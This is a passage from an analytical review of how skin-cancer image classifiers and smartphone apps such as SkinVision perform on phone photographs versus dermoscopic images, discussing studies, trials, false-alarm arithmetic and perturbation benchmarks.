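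With fixed thresholds, DERM's sensitivity for atypical moles was 86.4% on the iPhone 6S but 38.1% on the Samsung, consistent with 19 of 22 lesions and 8 of 21. It missed none of the 16 melanomas on the iPhone 6S or the Samsung, and one on the iPhone 11. Two pictures from the same phone would presumably also produce some disagreement, and Marsden and colleagues do not separate this from the effect of changing phones. Still, results differed more between brands than between the two iPhones, which suggests that the camera itself contributes.

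Kränke and colleagues used no dermoscopic lens. A dermatologist photographed the lesions from about 15 cm with the flash on, using one of five phones. The share of correct diagnoses was:

| Network | Android | iOS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze | 81.2% | 84.83% | 0.29 |
| Detect | 88.24% | 89.02% | 0.98 |

These differences are small, but only about 15% of the pictures came from iPhones. For analyze, the data are compatible with anything from a slight Android advantage to an iPhone advantage of about nine points. The iPhone and Android pictures also showed different lesions, and the reference diagnosis for most of them was the opinion of two dermatologists, without histopathology. The result therefore does not establish that the operating system is irrelevant, and the 39 phone photographs in the Heidelberg test are too few to show whether it matters.

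Camera quality seems to affect fine texture more than pigment. *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* reports on networks that grade cosmetic features of the face. The correlation between prediction and measurement for the visibility of cheek pores fell from 0.79 on images from a single-lens reflex camera to 0.51 on phone images, but for the number of pigment spots it was still 0.88 on phone images. A lesion classifier that relies on surface texture might also do worse on phone images, although nobody has shown this for skin cancer.

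### Uniform or varied training images

If capture conditions change a classifier's answers, training on varied images ought to help, because the network would learn to ignore the variation. Oloruntoba, Vestergaard and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Generalizability of Deep Learning Models Trained on Standardized and Nonstandardized Images*, found the opposite. They trained three networks of the same design, one on ISIC images from many devices and two on images that the company MoleMap had taken with a single type of camera. They then tested all three on images from other sources:

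| Training images | Danish family doctors | Queensland | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 from many devices | 0.759 | 0.850 | 0.763 |
| 25,331 from one device | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.815 |
| 177,475 from one device | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.828 |

The figures are AUCs for telling malignant from benign lesions. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because those networks were trained on the same number of images of each diagnosis. The network trained on uniform images did better on all three tests, although the small difference in Queensland could be chance (p = 0.35). On images held back from its own collection, it had scored lower than the network trained on varied images (0.877 against 0.950).

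Uniformity may not be the reason, because the MoleMap pictures may also have been better, as Oloruntoba and colleagues acknowledge. The two collections also differ in patients and in how doctors made the diagnoses. One author owned shares in MoleMap and another had received a research grant from it. More importantly for phone photographs, both matched networks learned only from dermoscopic images. ISIC's images come from many devices and vary in colour, sharpness and magnification, but they lack the range of distances, room lighting and backgrounds found in photographs taken with a phone alone.

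Image quality made more difference than the choice of training images. The Danish doctors had one hour of training and used an iPhone 6 with a dermoscopic attachment. Some of their pictures showed the lesion off-centre, cut off part of it or included several lesions. Three raters judged the quality of each image:

| Training images | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,331 from many devices | 0.591 | 0.757 | 0.794 |
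| 25,331 from one device | 0.735 | 0.795 | 0.864 |
| 177,475 from one device | 0.742 | 0.847 | 0.886 |

All three networks had a higher AUC on good images than on poor ones, by 0.13 to 0.20. There were few poor images, and the lowest AUC has a confidence interval of 0.389 to 0.778. The ratings also combine several faults into one grade, so the separate effects of focus, light and framing are unknown. Lesions that are hard to photograph may also be hard to diagnose, which could explain part of the difference.

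Training on varied phone photographs has not been tested as directly. Kränke and colleagues attribute their networks' robustness to training on pictures that untrained people took with many phones, but they did not compare them with a network trained on uniform pictures. Rikhye and colleagues tested a network trained on 194,461 varied images, mostly taken by clinicians. Its top three diagnoses included the right one for 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. In the tenth of the data with a recorded camera model, the team found no appreciable difference between camera models.

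The three-point gap may understate the effect of patients' photography, because the patients' cases seem to have been easier. Dermatologists were right 87% of the time on the patients' pictures and 79% on the clinicians'. A network unaffected by who took the pictures should also have done better on the easier cases. When the team resampled the cases so that both groups had the mix of conditions in the network's development data, dermatologists did 12 points better on the patients' pictures than on the clinicians', while the network did 5 points worse. Each case could also include up to six photographs, so a sharp picture could make up for a blurred one. A program that receives a single photograph would not have this benefit.

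## What do consumer skin-checking apps show?

A consumer skin-checking app gives a risk level or a likely diagnosis from a phone photograph of a spot. Tests of these apps show roughly how often the answer is right. The tests are less useful for measuring acquisition shift, because a poor threshold, weak training data or unusually difficult lesions can also make an app do badly.

### Ten apps, the same patients

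In the newest test, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026, a Northwestern University team compared ten apps' results with doctors' assessments of 193 patients. The team used two photographs from each patient, and all the apps were available in April 2026. According to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026), no app met the accuracy benchmarks for both flagging worrying lesions and ruling out harmless ones. Гоменюк (2026) gives the accuracy ranges in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report for the Russian science site N + 1.

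| | Lowest app | Highest app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 0% | about 80% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0% | 100% |

Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90%, and another had a specificity of about 80%, but no app had both. The app with the lowest specificity classified every benign lesion as suspicious.

Two apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was at most 15%. The test included only 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas, so an app could catch them all with little skill. Flagging 90% of lesions at random would catch all 20 about one time in eight (0.9²⁰ = 0.12), with a specificity of about 10%.

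Another app missed all 20 melanomas. It must rarely flag melanoma, since even an app that flagged one lesion in five at random would miss all 20 only about 1% of the time. Its threshold may be far too high, or its network may never have learned to recognise melanoma, but a single sensitivity figure is not enough to tell which.

All ten apps were tested on the same patients, so case mix cannot explain why one found 42% of the cancers and precancerous lesions and another found 96%. Most of this difference must come from the apps, including the threshold each developer set. Case mix and the use of ordinary photographs could still have lowered the results of all ten. Measuring the effect of the photographs would require dermoscopic images of the same lesions and apps that can process them.

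### SkinVision's conflicting results

SkinVision is the most studied app. It rates a lesion's risk from a close-up taken with the phone's camera, without a dermoscopic lens. In its validation studies, sensitivity was 87–95% and specificity was 70–78%. Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, found much lower values in Basel and list earlier tests with conflicting results.

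The highest sensitivity comes from a test that HealthExec's *Skin cancer may be diagnosable by algorithmic smartphone app* describes. Another pair of figures comes from two small studies that Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis* reports together. The table sets these beside the results in Jahn and colleagues' paper:

| Test of SkinVision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
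|---|---|---|
| 285 cancers and 6,000 benign lesions | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Multicentre study of 785 lesions, judged by histopathology | 89.8% | 32.9% |
| Two studies together, 252 lesions | 80% | 78% |
| Comparison with dermatologists | 73% | 83% |
| Comparison of three apps, on an iPhone | 56.8% | 50% |
| Basel, 61 biopsied lesions | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Basel, all 1,204 lesions | 41.3% | 82.9% |

Much of the variation in specificity comes from which benign lesions the tests included. Specificity was 32.9% and 60.0% in the two tests that relied only on histopathology for diagnosis, and so left out most ordinary moles. It was about 80% in the tests that included many ordinary moles.

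The test with a sensitivity of 95.1% used 285 cancers from two earlier clinical studies and the app's user database, while all 6,000 benign lesions came from the database. Clinic pictures may differ from users' own in light, distance and sharpness, and in this test those differences would partly coincide with the difference between cancers and benign lesions. The cancers from the clinical studies may also have been more obvious than those that users photograph at home. With 285 cancers, chance could account for an error of only two or three percentage points, so bias is the larger concern. Jahn and colleagues cite experts who, for similar reasons, think the figures are too high.

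### What the 41% sensitivity measures

Jahn and colleagues assessed 1,204 pigmented lesions on 114 patients, who had all had a melanoma or were at high risk of one. Trained staff used an iPhone SE to photograph almost every mole at least 3 mm wide and recorded whether the SkinVision app rated it high-risk. A dermatologist examined the same lesions, and two whole-body photography systems, FotoFinder's ATBM and Canfield's Vectra, scored dermoscopic images of them.

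The team biopsied only 61 lesions, so it needed a second reference standard for the rest. It counted a lesion as benign if the dermatologist and both machines agreed that it was, and as suspicious if any of them did not. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how SkinVision did on each group:

| Group of lesions | Rated high-risk | Not rated high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsied, melanoma | 5 | 1 | 6 |
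| Biopsied, not melanoma | 22 | 33 | 55 |
| Not biopsied, suspicious to the dermatologist or a machine | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Not biopsied, benign to all three | 193 | 936 | 1,129 |
| All lesions | 224 | 980 | 1,204 |

Against histopathology, shown in the first two rows, SkinVision had a sensitivity of 5 / 6 and a specificity of 33 / 55. The lower sensitivity, 41.3%, comes from combining the first three rows, in which SkinVision rated 31 of 75 lesions high-risk and so "missed" 44. But histopathology had shown that 33 of those 44 were not melanoma, so SkinVision was right about them. The combined standard counts them as misses because a dermatologist or another machine had given a false positive.

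The figure of 41.3% therefore mostly measures how often SkinVision agrees with two other classifiers, so it isn't comparable with 95.1%, which estimates the share of cancers the app finds. If the six confirmed melanomas were the only ones, SkinVision had a sensitivity of 83.3% (5 of 6) and a specificity of 81.7% (979 of 1,198), slightly higher than the specificity in its validation studies. The sensitivity estimate is very imprecise because, with only six melanomas, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to almost 100%.

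Jahn and colleagues' main complaint is over-detection, and their evidence for it is stronger. SkinVision rated 224 lesions high-risk, while the dermatologists thought nine were suspicious. These counts give a ratio of 25, but the paper gives 27, apparently from rounded percentages. The Basel data do not support the paper's estimate that relying on the app could mean 259 removals per melanoma. That estimate comes from multiplying 27 by 9.6, the number of lesions that dermatologists typically remove for each melanoma they find. Removing all 224 lesions would have found at least five melanomas, which works out to at most 45 removals per melanoma, still far too many.

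The study also allows a rough comparison of phone photographs with dermoscopic images. The FotoFinder and Canfield machines each detected five of the six melanomas, as SkinVision did, but flagged only 47 and 39 lesions in total. The phone app raised about five times as many false alarms as either machine. This difference would be expected if dermoscopic images show more about the lesion, but the three systems also use different networks and thresholds, so the instrument may not be the only cause. The biopsy rule also favoured the machines, because their alarms could lead to a biopsy and SkinVision's could not. Any melanoma that only SkinVision flagged would be among the 193 unbiopsied lesions and count as a false alarm.

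Across all 1,204 lesions, dermoscopic images produced fewer false alarms than phone photographs. Among the biopsied lesions alone, however, FotoFinder's machine had a specificity of 40.0%, below SkinVision's 60.0%. Many harmless lesions were in this group because the machine had flagged them, which lowered its specificity. The biopsy results alone could therefore wrongly suggest that phone photographs produce fewer false alarms.

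### Who takes the pictures

Trained staff took the pictures in Basel, so poor photography by the public can't explain the disappointing results there. Trained people also took the pictures in most other app research. Freeman (2020), in *Algorithm based smartphone apps for assessment of the risk of skin cancer*, reviewed nine studies, published up to April 2019, of six apps. Clinicians in these studies chose the lesions and took the photographs, and the apps could not evaluate many of the images. SkinVision had the best results of the six, but Physics World notes that it would probably do worse in ordinary use.

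In later tests, professionals have mostly taken the photographs. In a study of how closely commercial apps agree with one another, a medical student took all the pictures, and the researchers acknowledged that the public may be less skilled, according to HCPLive's *Study compares artificial intelligence smartphone applications for skin cancer*. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) uploaded 102 existing pictures to ChatGPT and three skin apps. The pictures came from DDI, a Stanford collection photographed by clinic staff. Uploading makes the comparison fair because every app receives an identical picture, but it bypasses any guidance or quality check in an app's own camera screen.

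Choosing which lesion to photograph matters as much as taking the photograph. When a patient has many spots, a clinician decides which ones to photograph. Someone using an app at home may photograph a harmless dark mole and ignore the pale bump beside it, so the classifier never assesses the bump.

*From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 paper, contrasts apps that claim 95% sensitivity in retrospective tests with results below 80% among lay users, and attributes the gap to poor lighting, varied phone cameras and cluttered backgrounds in home photographs. These problems very probably do reduce accuracy, but SkinVision's results don't fit the explanation well. The network behind the 95.1% figure was trained on 131,873 pictures taken by 31,449 users, and 6,000 of its test pictures also came from users, as HealthExec reports. In Basel, where the app did worse, professionals took the photographs. Differences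 in the lesions and reference standards explain more of the disagreement between these two results than who took the photographs.

### SkinVision at home

In 2019 the Dutch health insurer CZ offered the SkinVision app free to 2.2 million adults, and about 2% installed it. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,960 of the users through their insurance claims and compared each with three similar people who had not used the app.

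The users submitted 64,128 pictures from their own phones, and SkinVision could not evaluate 3,055 of them (4.8%). Rejecting a bad picture is safer than guessing if the user tries again, but it makes accuracy figures harder to interpret because they usually cover only accepted pictures. If an app had a sensitivity of 87% on accepted pictures but could not evaluate 4.8% of the pictures of cancers, and those users gave up, it would flag only 83% of the photographed cancers.

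SkinVision rated 15,083 of the remaining 61,073 pictures high-risk, about one in four. This rate allows a rough check of its specificity outside the clinic. If 1% of the pictures showed cancer and the network caught 87% of those, it flagged about 24% of the harmless lesions, for a specificity of 76%. That is within the 70–78% from its validation studies, so home photography does not seem to have caused many extra false alarms. The check does not test sensitivity, which is the greater concern. In Heidelberg, the classifier had higher specificity on photographs than on dermoscopic images but missed many more cancers.

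Remote dermatologists also reviewed the pictures. They lowered 5,098 of the high-risk ratings, about a third, and raised 1,277 of the 45,990 low-risk ones. There were no routine biopsies to confirm who was right. But if the dermatologists were usually correct, those 5,098 pictures contained enough information to recognise a harmless lesion, so the errors would have come from the classifier rather than the phone's camera.

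Users had more insurance claims for skin lesions than the comparison group:

| People with a claim for | App users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or a precancerous lesion | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| A nevus or another benign growth | 5.9% | 1.7% |

For every extra person with a claim for a cancer or precancerous lesion, about three extra people had a claim for something benign. Smak Gregoor and colleagues put the cost at €2,567 per additional cancer or precancerous lesion.

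The ratings carried some information. Among users who received at least one high-risk rating, 9.1% later had a claim for a cancer or precancerous lesion, compared with about 6% of matched non-users. Among users who received only low-risk ratings, 4.3% had such a claim, compared with about 4% of their matches. Receiving only low-risk ratings therefore did not indicate a lower cancer risk than that of similar non-users. A claim may not concern the photographed lesion, so these figures cannot be used to calculate the app's sensitivity.

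People who install a skin cancer app are probably more worried about their skin than people who do not. A randomised trial can remove that difference, which matching on age or medical history cannot do. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports the first results of such a trial, presented by the Rotterdam dermatologist Marlies Wakkee at a congress in Prague in 2026. Just over 19,000 insured adults agreed to take part and were randomly assigned to receive or not receive free access to SkinVision for a year. The company supported the trial.

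| Share of participants within 12 months | With the app | Without the app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.26% | 0.31% | 0.68 |
| Any skin cancer | 2.66% | 2.27% | 0.10 |
| Precancerous lesion | 6.9% | 6.3% | 0.23 |
| Visit for a benign lesion | 3.9% | 2.6% | <0.001 |

Wakkee's team had expected the app to turn up more cancers and was "a bit flabbergasted" that it did not, but the trial does not rule out that benefit. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in skin cancer runs from roughly 0.05 percentage points fewer with the app to 0.8 points more. The earlier comparison found about 30% more people with cancer claims among app users. The same increase in this trial would be about 0.7 points, which is within the interval. The trial's evidence on melanoma is even weaker, with only about 25 cases in one group and 29 in the other.

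The results for benign lesions are more informative. In the trial, access to the app raised visits by half, whereas in the earlier study, users had more than three times as many benign claims as non-users. The two studies counted slightly different things, but much of the larger gap in the earlier study was probably due to the kind of person who installs such an app.

The trial may also have underestimated the app's benefit. Wakkee pointed out that participants knew the study was about checking suspicious spots, which may have prompted people without the app to see their doctors, leaving fewer diagnoses for the app to add. Trial participants were nearly three times as likely as people who had ignored the invitation to be diagnosed with skin cancer or a precancerous lesion (6.7% against 2.4%).

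### False alarms without any change of camera

Even an app whose accuracy survived the move to home photographs intact would be wrong most of the time when it raised an alarm. Take the lower end of SkinVision's validated range, 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and suppose that people photograph 10,000 lesions of which 1% are cancers. The app flags 87 of the 100 cancers. It also flags 30% of the 9,900 benign lesions, which is 2,970. The share of alarms that are correct is

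87 / (87 + 2,970) = 2.8%

About 34 of every 35 alarms are false, even without acquisition shift, because false alarms come from benign lesions, which outnumber cancers by 99 to 1. For half the alarms to be correct at this sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.1%. At 90% specificity, which would be a large improvement on any validated figure for SkinVision, about 8% of alarms would be correct.

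The same app looks far better in a typical accuracy test. If half the lesions in the test set are malignant, as in Shah and Agarwal's 102 pictures, 74% of its alarms would be correct. Far fewer of the lesions people check at home are malignant, so a buyer who read that figure and then got many false alarms might well blame the phone by mistake.

The share of correct alarms is also useless for detecting a real acquisition shift. The Heidelberg classifier's results on dermoscopic images and on photographs of the same lesions, applied to 10,000 lesions with 1% cancers, come out like this:

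| | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms | Alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic images | 88 | 12 | 3,066 | 2.8% |
| Photographs | 61 | 39 | 2,044 | 2.9% |

The classifier misses more than three times as many cancers on photographs as on dermoscopic images. The share of its alarms that are correct barely changes, because false alarms fall by about the same proportion as cancers caught. Complaints about false alarms would therefore not reveal the additional missed cancers.

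Missed cancers are also much harder to notice than false alarms, because a doctor can identify a false alarm, while a user who gets a false "low risk" rating may do nothing. According to MDedge, Wakkee's team asked 50 patients who wanted to see their family doctor about a lesion whether they would still go if the app rated it low-risk, and half said they would stay at home. If half of users did stay at home, six or seven of the 13 cancers that the app misses in the first example would go unexamined for the time being. Survey answers are a weak guide to behaviour, and the team has begun a follow-up study of what people actually do.

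### Can an app's failure be blamed on the phone?

Attributing an app's errors to acquisition shift requires knowing what kind of image its network was trained on. If it was trained on phone photographs, a poor result on phone photographs is not a failure to transfer from dermoscopy. Developers seldom disclose this information. HCPLive reports that in the study of agreement between apps, only one app's maker disclosed even the type of algorithm. *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis of 41 apps that criticised opaque development and thin supporting evidence.

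SkinVision was trained on pictures its users took with their own phones, so the instrument is the same in training and in use. Any loss of accuracy from using a phone should therefore come mainly from what a photograph leaves out, not from a lack of photographs in training. This means the false alarms in Basel don't show how a dermoscopy-trained network would perform on photographs. ModelDerm's results also suggest that training on photographs doesn't remove the loss, since it was trained mostly on photographs and its AUC still fell by 0.18 on those in MIDAS.

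Kränke and colleagues tested two networks from SkinScreener, an app made by the Austrian company Medaia, and reported much better results than SkinVision's. But a dermatologist took the photographs, and the two apps were not tested on the same lesions, so the study does not show that SkinScreener has solved a problem that SkinVision could not.

European certification in class 1 or class IIa does not guarantee a particular sensitivity on pictures that patients take. When Freeman's review appeared, these apps were in class 1, the low-risk class that also covers plasters and reading glasses, according to Physics World. Jahn and colleagues report that SkinVision's maker had certified the app itself, and they doubt that this protects the public well enough. SkinScreener is in the higher class IIa.

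The evidence is most in question for DERM Zero, which Skin Analytics announced in June 2026 as certified for use on a standard smartphone. The company's earlier product, DERM, did well in the camera comparisons by Phillips and colleagues and by Marsden and colleagues, but always with a dermoscopic lens attached, so those results don't apply to a phone without one.

How much accuracy DERM Zero loses without the lens would depend on how the company built it. If it used the old network unchanged, it might lose sensitivity as happened in Heidelberg. A network retrained on ordinary photographs should lose less. A clinic that already uses DERM could easily test this directly. The patient would first photograph each suspicious lesion without the lens, and staff would then photograph it with the lens and again without it. Comparing accuracy on the two staff pictures would measure the effect of the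 lens, and comparing the patient's picture with the staff picture taken without the lens would measure the effect of the photographer.

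## Do blur and colour tests anticipate the failures?

Measuring acquisition shift directly requires patients, both dermoscopic images and smartphone photographs, and confirmed diagnoses. A perturbation test needs only existing dermoscopic images, which a developer blurs or recolours by computer to see whether the classifier's output changes. Several teams have found that small alterations change the output of skin lesion classifiers. No published study appears to have checked whether these results predict the accuracy lost on photographs, and indirect evidence suggests that they understate it.

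### How a perturbation test works

The tester applies one alteration at a set strength to every image, then runs the same classifier on the original and altered versions. Altering the image does not change the lesion's diagnosis, so the test needs no new biopsies.

Write I(x, y) for the value of the pixel at position (x, y) in one colour, from 0 to 255. Gaussian blur replaces it with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

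I′(x, y) = Σ G(u, v) · I(x − u, y − v), where G(u, v) = e^(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²) / (2πσ²)

The sum runs over all offsets (u, v), and a larger σ gives more blur. Fine patterns lose the most contrast. Stripes that repeat every p pixels keep a fraction e^(−2π²σ²/p²) of their contrast. When a dermoscopic image of a field 14 mm wide is shrunk to 224 pixels across, lines half a millimetre apart repeat every 8 pixels. A blur with σ = 2 leaves them 29% of their contrast, while a pattern that repeats every 2.5 mm keeps 95%.

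The other common alterations change each pixel by itself:

| Alteration | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | I′ = b · I | Lightens the image if b is above 1, darkens it if b is below 1 |
| Contrast | I′ = m + c · (I − m), where m is the image's average value | Flattens the image if c is below 1 |
| Colour cast | R′ = r · R, G′ = g · G, B′ = b · B | Tints the image if the three gains differ |

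Multiplying the red, green and blue values by 1.1, 1 and 0.8 imitates a yellowish lamp and turns a brown mole of (110, 70, 50) into (121, 70, 40). Strong brightening destroys information, as overexposure does. At a brightness factor of 1.9, skin of (180, 140, 120) should become (342, 266, 228), but the file caps each value at 255 and stores (255, 255, 228).

Testers then measure the accuracy drop and the flip rate. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the altered ones. The flip rate is the share of images whose malignancy score crosses the decision threshold in either direction. If altering 100 images makes 10 correct answers wrong and 8 wrong answers correct, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the flip rate is 18%.

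### The skin benchmarks

Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, built a public test from 319 dermoscopic images from Munich, 194 of melanomas and 125 of nevi, all with biopsy results. The unaltered set is called SAM (Skin Archive Munich). SAM-C contains low-quality versions, such as blurred ones, and tests accuracy. SAM-P contains subtle changes, such as a gradual rise in brightness, and tests whether the answers stay stable. The team keeps the diagnoses private and scores the answers that developers send in. All four network designs it tried were susceptible to both kinds of alteration.

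A later experiment, reprinted in Haggenmüller's *The Skin Classification Project* (2023), compared SAM-C and SAM-P with real images from other clinics. It tested networks that were each made by averaging the internal weights of several others. The averaged networks did better on dermoscopic images from other clinics and were more stable on SAM-P, but did no better on SAM-C. A developer who tested only on SAM-C would have missed the improvement on real images. This is one comparison, and all its images were dermoscopic.

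*MedMNIST-C* covers 12 medical image collections, including DermaMNIST, a repackaged version of HAM10000. For the dermoscopic part, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, chose 15 alterations and applied each at five strengths:

| Group | Alterations |
|---|---|
| Digital | JPEG compression, pixelation |
| Noise | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot |
| Blur | Defocus, motion, zoom |
| Colour | Brightness up, brightness down, contrast up, contrast down |
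| Specific to dermoscopy | Black corners, printed characters |

The colour group does not include a colour cast, although white balance is one of the most obvious differences between phones. Black corners come from the dermatoscope, so a phone photograph would not normally have them.

The benchmark's main measure is the balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. For each alteration, Di Salvo and colleagues add up a network's balanced errors over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick:

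BE = Σ error of the network / Σ error of AlexNet

A second measure, the relative balanced error, subtracts each network's error on unaltered images before dividing. The choice of measure can change which network looks more robust. Across all 12 collections, the average balanced accuracy of the network VGG16 fell by 14.6 percentage points, from 80.5% to 65.9%, and AlexNet's fell by 15.8 points. But VGG16's relative balanced error is 114, and AlexNet's is 100 by definition, so VGG16 lost more on this measure. This is probably because the benchmark averages ratios, and a ratio can be very large for an alteration that hardly affected AlexNet.

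The dermoscopic results also show that robustness to one alteration can carry over poorly to another. A ResNet18 network had an AUC of 0.781 on the altered DermaMNIST images. Adding the same alterations to its training images raised the AUC by 0.163, but training it on alterations from different groups than those in the test raised the AUC by only 0.068. Since less than half of the benefit carried over from one computer alteration to another, good results on blur and brightness are weak evidence that a classifier will do well on photographs.

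Khan and Ahmad (2026), in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images*, added objects to the picture instead. They took 500 dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019 and drew one of three things on each: hairs, a measuring scale near the lower edge, or blurred light reflections. They compared six classifiers, including their own, CUDE, which tries to separate features of the lesion from features of the way the image was captured. The relative drop is the fall in balanced accuracy divided by its original value:

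| Classifier | Original images | With added objects | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDE | 89.7% | 85.2% | 5.0% |
| Five averaged ResNet-152 networks | 87.3% | 78.9% | 9.6% |
| Majority vote of several networks | 86.4% | 76.5% | 11.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.1% | 74.8% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.3% | 73.1% | 13.3% |
| FactorVAE | 83.9% | 72.3% | 13.8% |

The six classifiers rank in the same order by accuracy on the original images as by relative drop, so the test added nothing to ordinary accuracy for choosing between them. CUDE's large lead also partly reflects an advantage from its training, which used images with hairs, rulers and reflections to teach it to ignore them. The figures for original images appear to come from the whole held-out set of about 5,000, so some of each drop could reflect the choice of the 500 images. Khan and Ahmad call the protocol a controlled stress test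 and warn that it does not represent the full range of real acquisition shift.

### Computer alterations and real repeat pictures

A few studies have compared alterations made by computer with real differences between pictures of the same lesion. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained four classifiers of the same design to tell melanoma from nevus. Model A was trained on all their images, Model B only on dermoscopic images, Model C only on clinical photographs, and Model D only on photographs taken at a veterans' clinic in San Francisco. Each model averages the outputs of five networks. The paper mainly reports results for Model A and describes those for the others as similar.

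One of the seven test sets contained 101 lesions from consecutive teledermatology cases, in which a dermatologist judges pictures sent from elsewhere. The team set Model A's threshold at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where its sensitivity matched that of 14 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy. The team then rotated and mirrored the pictures and changed their brightness and contrast. At least one of these alterations changed the model's decision for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%). Across all the test sets, the share of lesions with a changed decision ranged from 6.5% to 22%.

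Most alterations barely changed the predicted melanoma probability. The median change was 0.014 in the three test sets that dermatologists had also judged, so many of the flips probably came from lesions that already scored close to the threshold. The instability surprised Young and colleagues because the training had already included images with altered rotation, brightness and contrast.

Clinic staff photographed 79 of the teledermatology lesions more than once during the same visit. Model A gave inconsistent decisions on 24 of them (30%), about twice the rate for computer alterations. This difference may not mean that computer alterations understate real variation, because the two rates are not directly comparable. The repeat pictures could differ in angle and magnification, and some lesions may have had one picture taken with a dermatoscope and another without. In those cases, a changed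 decision would include the effect of switching between the two kinds of picture, which is the shift a blur test is supposed to predict. Staff may also have taken extra pictures of the more puzzling lesions. With so few lesions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 10–24% for the alterations and 21–41% for the repeats.

The flip rate also depends on the number of versions of each image. A lesion counts as inconsistent if any version gets a different decision, so adding versions gives it more chances to flip. If each version had an independent 3% chance of flipping, 6% of lesions would count as inconsistent with two versions and 26% with ten. A flip rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many versions of each image were tested.

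Other tests in the same study revealed failures that blur and colour tests could not. Young and colleagues gave Model A pictures of actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, conditions absent from its training data. When it called these melanoma, it was about as confident as it was on real melanomas. Versions of the models trained to abstain when unsure did not reject the keratoses more often than melanomas. Model A was also overconfident on the teledermatology pictures, where its probabilities implied an accuracy of 90.7% but its actual accuracy was 77.2%. Altering an image does not change the diagnosis, so testing only altered melanomas and nevi would not show a developer how the classifier handles other conditions.

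Model B was trained only on dermoscopic images, yet it did about as well as dermatologists on clinical photographs. This seems to contradict the idea that dermoscopy-trained classifiers do badly on photographs. The network tested by Brinker and colleagues had also matched dermatologists, but the two results are not fully independent, because the test sets of Young and colleagues included the same 100 photographs. Neither result shows how much accuracy the classifier lost on photographs. But if Model B was as unstable under rotation and brightness changes as the paper implies, a classifier can do poorly on a perturbation test and still do respectably on photographs.

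### Repeat pictures through a dermatoscope

Comparing computer-altered images with repeat dermoscopic images avoids the mix of instruments in the teledermatology set. Maron, Haggenmüller and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions*, using three network designs, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16. They made 11 altered copies of one test set, each with a single change in orientation, zoom or brightness, and six more that combined stronger changes. Another test set had at least two separately taken dermoscopic images of every lesion.

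On the 11 singly altered copies, the AUC stayed at about 0.9, roughly the same as on the original images, but the decisions were less stable. ResNet50's flip rate, averaged over five training runs, ranged from 3.5% to 12.2% depending on the alteration. On the real repeats, the three networks were less stable than under single alterations and more stable than under the combined ones. Computer alterations can therefore produce about as much instability as retaking a dermoscopic image. The repeats were a fairly mild test, though, because the team sorted them by hand and compared only pictures that looked alike.

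The same experiment gives reason to doubt that computer alterations can identify the better classifier. The team tried three ways of making the networks more stable, including training with stronger alterations. The methods clearly reduced flips on altered images but reduced them little or not at all on real repeats. For some networks, a method that had helped on altered images made flips on real repeats slightly more common. Some pairs of nearly identical pictures got opposite diagnoses whichever method the team used.

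Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*, found a similar mismatch in 656 lesions with six dermoscopic images each. When they averaged a network's scores over several computer-altered copies of one picture, a standard way to steady the output, the AUC rose from 0.905 to 0.929. However, the scores varied at least as much between real pictures of the same lesion as without averaging. Averaging over real pictures instead reduced the typical gap between the highest and lowest score in a series of three from 0.149 to 0.115. They suggest that testing on real pictures may differ substantially from testing in a simulated setting.

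The most useful comparison with photographs involves Moleanalyzer pro, the classifier in the Heidelberg paired-image test. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues ran it on 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions from the same clinic. The images of each lesion differed in rotation or zoom (30× or 40×), or were simply retaken. The malignancy score changed by 0.102 on average, and the decision flipped 7.5% of the time.

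Moleanalyzer pro's decision flipped between the dermoscopic image and the photograph for 114 of 350 lesions (32.6%), about four times the 7.5% rate for repeat dermoscopic images of the 385 lesions. Most of the flips must therefore come from the move to photographs or from differences between the two groups of lesions. The 385 lesions were easier to classify, with an AUC of 0.947 compared with 0.866, so fewer of them probably scored near the threshold. Repeat images of the 350 lesions might have flipped somewhat more than 7.5% of the time, but the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain a fourfold gap.

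### What altering a dermoscopic image cannot do

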